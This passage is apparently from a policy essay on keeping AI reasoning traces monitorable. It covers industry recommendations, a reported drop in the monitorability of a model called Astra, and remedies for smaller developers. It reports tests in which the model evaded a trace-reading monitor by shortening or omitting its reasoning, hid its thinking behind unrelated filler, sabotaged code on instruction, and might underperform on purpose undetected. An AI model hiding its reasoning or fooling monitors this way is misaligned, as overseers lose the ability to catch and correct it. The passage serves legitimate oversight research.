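The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) comes closer to a position held by companies. It recommends that they publish evaluations, avoid training traces to "look nice", prefer designs that need written text for long reasoning, and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. The recommendations about training and design both begin with "all else equal", and the Forum adds that other considerations may override its advice. Its example of good conduct is a developer that gives up a slight capability gain that would make the trace much less legible, which few firms would find difficult. The brief has no example of a firm giving up a large gain or a large saving.

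The Forum also declines to recommend that developers publish raw traces, because public exposure might push them to tidy up the reasoning. Open-weight developers can't avoid that exposure. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be harmless, it scored the traces as well as the answers, which is the kind of pressure the Forum hopes to avoid. But *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, an essay by one of the policy report's three authors, credits DeepSeek with considerable efforts to make R1's reasoning readable. DeepSeek evidently saw some value in legible text, even though it had fewer chips than its American rivals.

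Of all the advice, firms have best followed the advice about publishing, at least in OpenAI's case. OpenAI included monitorability results in the system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra, although the Astra results were bad. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also announced that it was expanding its monitoring of reasoning traces.

The advice about design has been followed less closely. OpenAI released a model with recurrent depth about seven months after the Forum's brief. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the first reports were true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". He wrote this before Pachocki explained that the technique played a limited part in Astra.

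A firm can go against the advice about training without meaning to, and outsiders may learn of it only if the firm tells them. *Astra is hard to monitor* cites a risk report in which Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally put pressure on its models' traces.

### What happened to Astra's reasoning

*Monitoring Monitorability* reports OpenAI's 2025 comparison of its own models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. OpenAI's models tended to be more monitorable at the highest effort settings, but this result comes only from tests that didn't require tools.

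In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When nobody encouraged the model to hide anything, most of the decline came from shorter, less informative traces. The gap was widest at medium effort, where Astra wrote much less than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often wrote almost nothing. Monitorability mostly recovered when Astra wrote longer traces, but it stayed lower in a few tests, including one on destructive actions.

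Researchers had looked for this link between short traces and weaker monitoring in small models, and it has now appeared in one of the most capable models in the world. Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence and said it didn't come from direct pressure on the traces or from the new architecture. Pachocki added that models now work in settings where reasoning blends into communication with people and other AIs, and that developers have to supervise some of that communication. OpenAI doesn't name cost as a cause, and the finding isn't evidence that a wish to save money caused the drop.

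*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes part of this account, arguing that the decline looks too steep to come from capability alone. It adds that OpenAI had reported in March that reinforcement learning made models less able to control their traces, whereas Astra's ability to do so grew during training. Recurrent depth, changes in the training data or accidental pressure on the traces might explain the rest of the decline. Outsiders can't determine the cause without access to OpenAI's experiments.

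If recurrent depth caused the loss of monitorability, smaller developers could avoid it by choosing a different design. But if greater capability caused it, they will lose monitorability as they catch up, even if they never try to save tokens.

OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also measured how well Astra could hide its reasoning.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
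|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction about how to write its trace (OpenAI, traces of 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys such an instruction (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time with no written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor of the trace detects, when told to evade it (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

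Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person nearly nine times as long as those its predecessor could solve, though AISI, which measured this, warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra was told not to think about the question in its trace, and it described sunlight on a wooden desk before giving the right answer.

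In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the reasoning trace caught every successful attack until OpenAI told Astra that the monitor existed. Astra then wrote much shorter traces, for a reason unrelated to any length penalty, and the monitor caught far fewer attacks. In some successful attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning, even at the highest effort settings.

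Monitors that saw Astra's actions as well did much better. One caught every attack on the decoy, and when OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage its code, a sensitive monitor with access to everything caught almost all of the sabotage. Astra also failed to hide its reasoning on maths problems hard enough to require a trace. But OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming on purpose.

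These are mostly tests in which OpenAI told the model to misbehave. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to misbehave without being told to. OpenAI has pledged not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is safe. It hasn't said what the limit is, so nobody else can tell when OpenAI has reached it.

Astra also shows that a leading firm's readable traces may be of little help to its customers. Customers get at most summaries of the traces, and AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing during long simulated cyberattacks.

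### Whether the proposed remedies reach smaller developers

Delaney and colleagues consider voluntary agreements, domestic rules and international agreements. Other proposals rely on publishing evaluations or a standard set of indicators. Any of these measures could bind a leading firm. The table shows who could check compliance at other developers.

| Remedy | Who could check an open-weight developer | Who could check a deployer that retrains the model |
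|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Other signatories, by testing the public weights | Nobody, unless the deployer signs and opens its records |
| Domestic rule | A regulator in the same country | A regulator with the power to inspect |
| Purchasing requirement | The buyer | The buyer, if it sees the traces from its own work |
| International agreement | Inspectors in any member country | Each government, within its own borders |
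| Published evaluations | Anyone who can afford to run them | Customers, if the deployer shows them traces |
| Disclosure indicators | Anyone, except for facts about training | An outsider to whom the deployer gives access |

Voluntary agreements are the weakest way to reach smaller developers. Jasmine Wang of OpenAI has called for several labs to commit to avoiding latent reasoning, and Kokotajlo wants an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Firms with a public reputation for safety are the most likely to sign. A small developer outside the agreement could undercut its members, and would gain more from doing so the longer they complied.

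How long developers would keep their models' reasoning readable depends on the monitorability tax, the efficiency they give up by doing so. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* reports an informal survey of technical safety researchers on how much more efficient latent reasoning might be by the time AI matches people at most tasks. The median guess was a factor of ten, though the guesses varied enormously. The author suspects that anything above about three would be too tempting to resist. A developer short of chips would need a very good reason to turn down a tenfold saving in compute.

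According to the same essay, an agreement could backfire. If firms held back for a few years and then abandoned it together, they might apply a large stock of chips to the newly permitted designs all at once, and capabilities could jump dangerously. The author is undecided but leans towards preserving readable reasoning anyway.

A domestic rule could require a monitorable trace from every sufficiently advanced model. This threshold would exclude most small developers by design, although the best open-weight models might meet it. Pachocki makes a similar proposal in *An Alien Mind* (2026), calling for safety standards that developers must meet before they continue. He suggests that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

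An American rule couldn't govern how Moonshot trains a model in China, but it could apply to an American company that serves the model. An inspector would have to look at the version the company runs, because it may differ from the public weights Moonshot released.

Governments can also refuse to buy AI systems whose reasoning falls below some level of monitorability. This may be the best way to reach deployers, because a buyer can ask for the traces from its own tasks regardless of who trained the model or how many times it has been retrained since. But it affects only companies that want to sell to governments, and a company could keep long traces for governments and short ones for everyone else.

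An international agreement would be the most direct way to bind Chinese developers. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* describes such an agreement as difficult but possible if the United States and China both came to see monitoring as essential to safety. Public weights would make part of the verification unusually easy, since an inspector could test a Chinese model without entering a Chinese laboratory. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments start building the means of verification now, before they know which kind of agreement they will need.

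Outside groups can test smaller developers' models and publish the results without the developers' consent. OpenAI didn't need Moonshot's permission to test Kimi K2 Thinking. An independent group could run the same tests on each new Kimi, DeepSeek and Mistral model whose weights are public and report whether monitorability was rising or falling. If a developer made its model harder to monitor by compressing its reasoning carelessly, the report would show this publicly, and customers might care even if the developer didn't.

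The disclosure indicators in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* would also be easier to apply to open-weight models than to closed ones. Two indicators describe the trace itself (how natural its language is and how faithful it is), and two describe how well monitoring works (detection and uplift). No leading firm covers the full set, although each indicator has been reported by at least one of the three firms in the audit. The paper also calls for developers to give outsiders access to the traces, which an open-weight developer does automatically, and outsiders could calculate the indicators themselves.

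Redwood Research wants companies to report opaque serial depth, roughly the number of consecutive steps a model can perform without writing anything down. In the looping example, this depth would rise from 100 to 200 layers. An outside evaluator would verify the figure by interviewing employees, so a firm could keep its design secret. Employees could also report false claims in confidence. The companies would publish the same measure for open-weight models for comparison.

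Redwood would apply this to every general model inside a company if the model is at least as capable as the best public models were six months earlier. Going by Cloutier and colleagues' timings, the strongest open-weight developers would be close to that threshold and most small ones far below it.

Opaque serial depth would expose a move to latent reasoning, but it would miss a length penalty. Training a model to skip steps in its trace doesn't change the number of layers, so the measure stays the same even as the trace gets shorter. Redwood also proposes tests that could catch this. An evaluator gives the model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and checks whether it can finish the second without alerting a monitor. The evaluator first simply instructs the model to avoid detection, then tries a better prompt, and finally retrains the model to hide well.

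Retraining could also help evaluators deal with deployers. Nobody can follow every private copy of an open-weight model, but an evaluator can retrain the public version as a deployer might to save money. Nvidia's researchers cut the length of one model's responses by 54% using only public maths problems. An evaluator could apply the same recipe to each major open-weight release and publish how much less effective a monitor becomes. Deployers, their customers and regulators would then know how much shortening a model's reasoning weakens monitoring, though not which deployers had done it.
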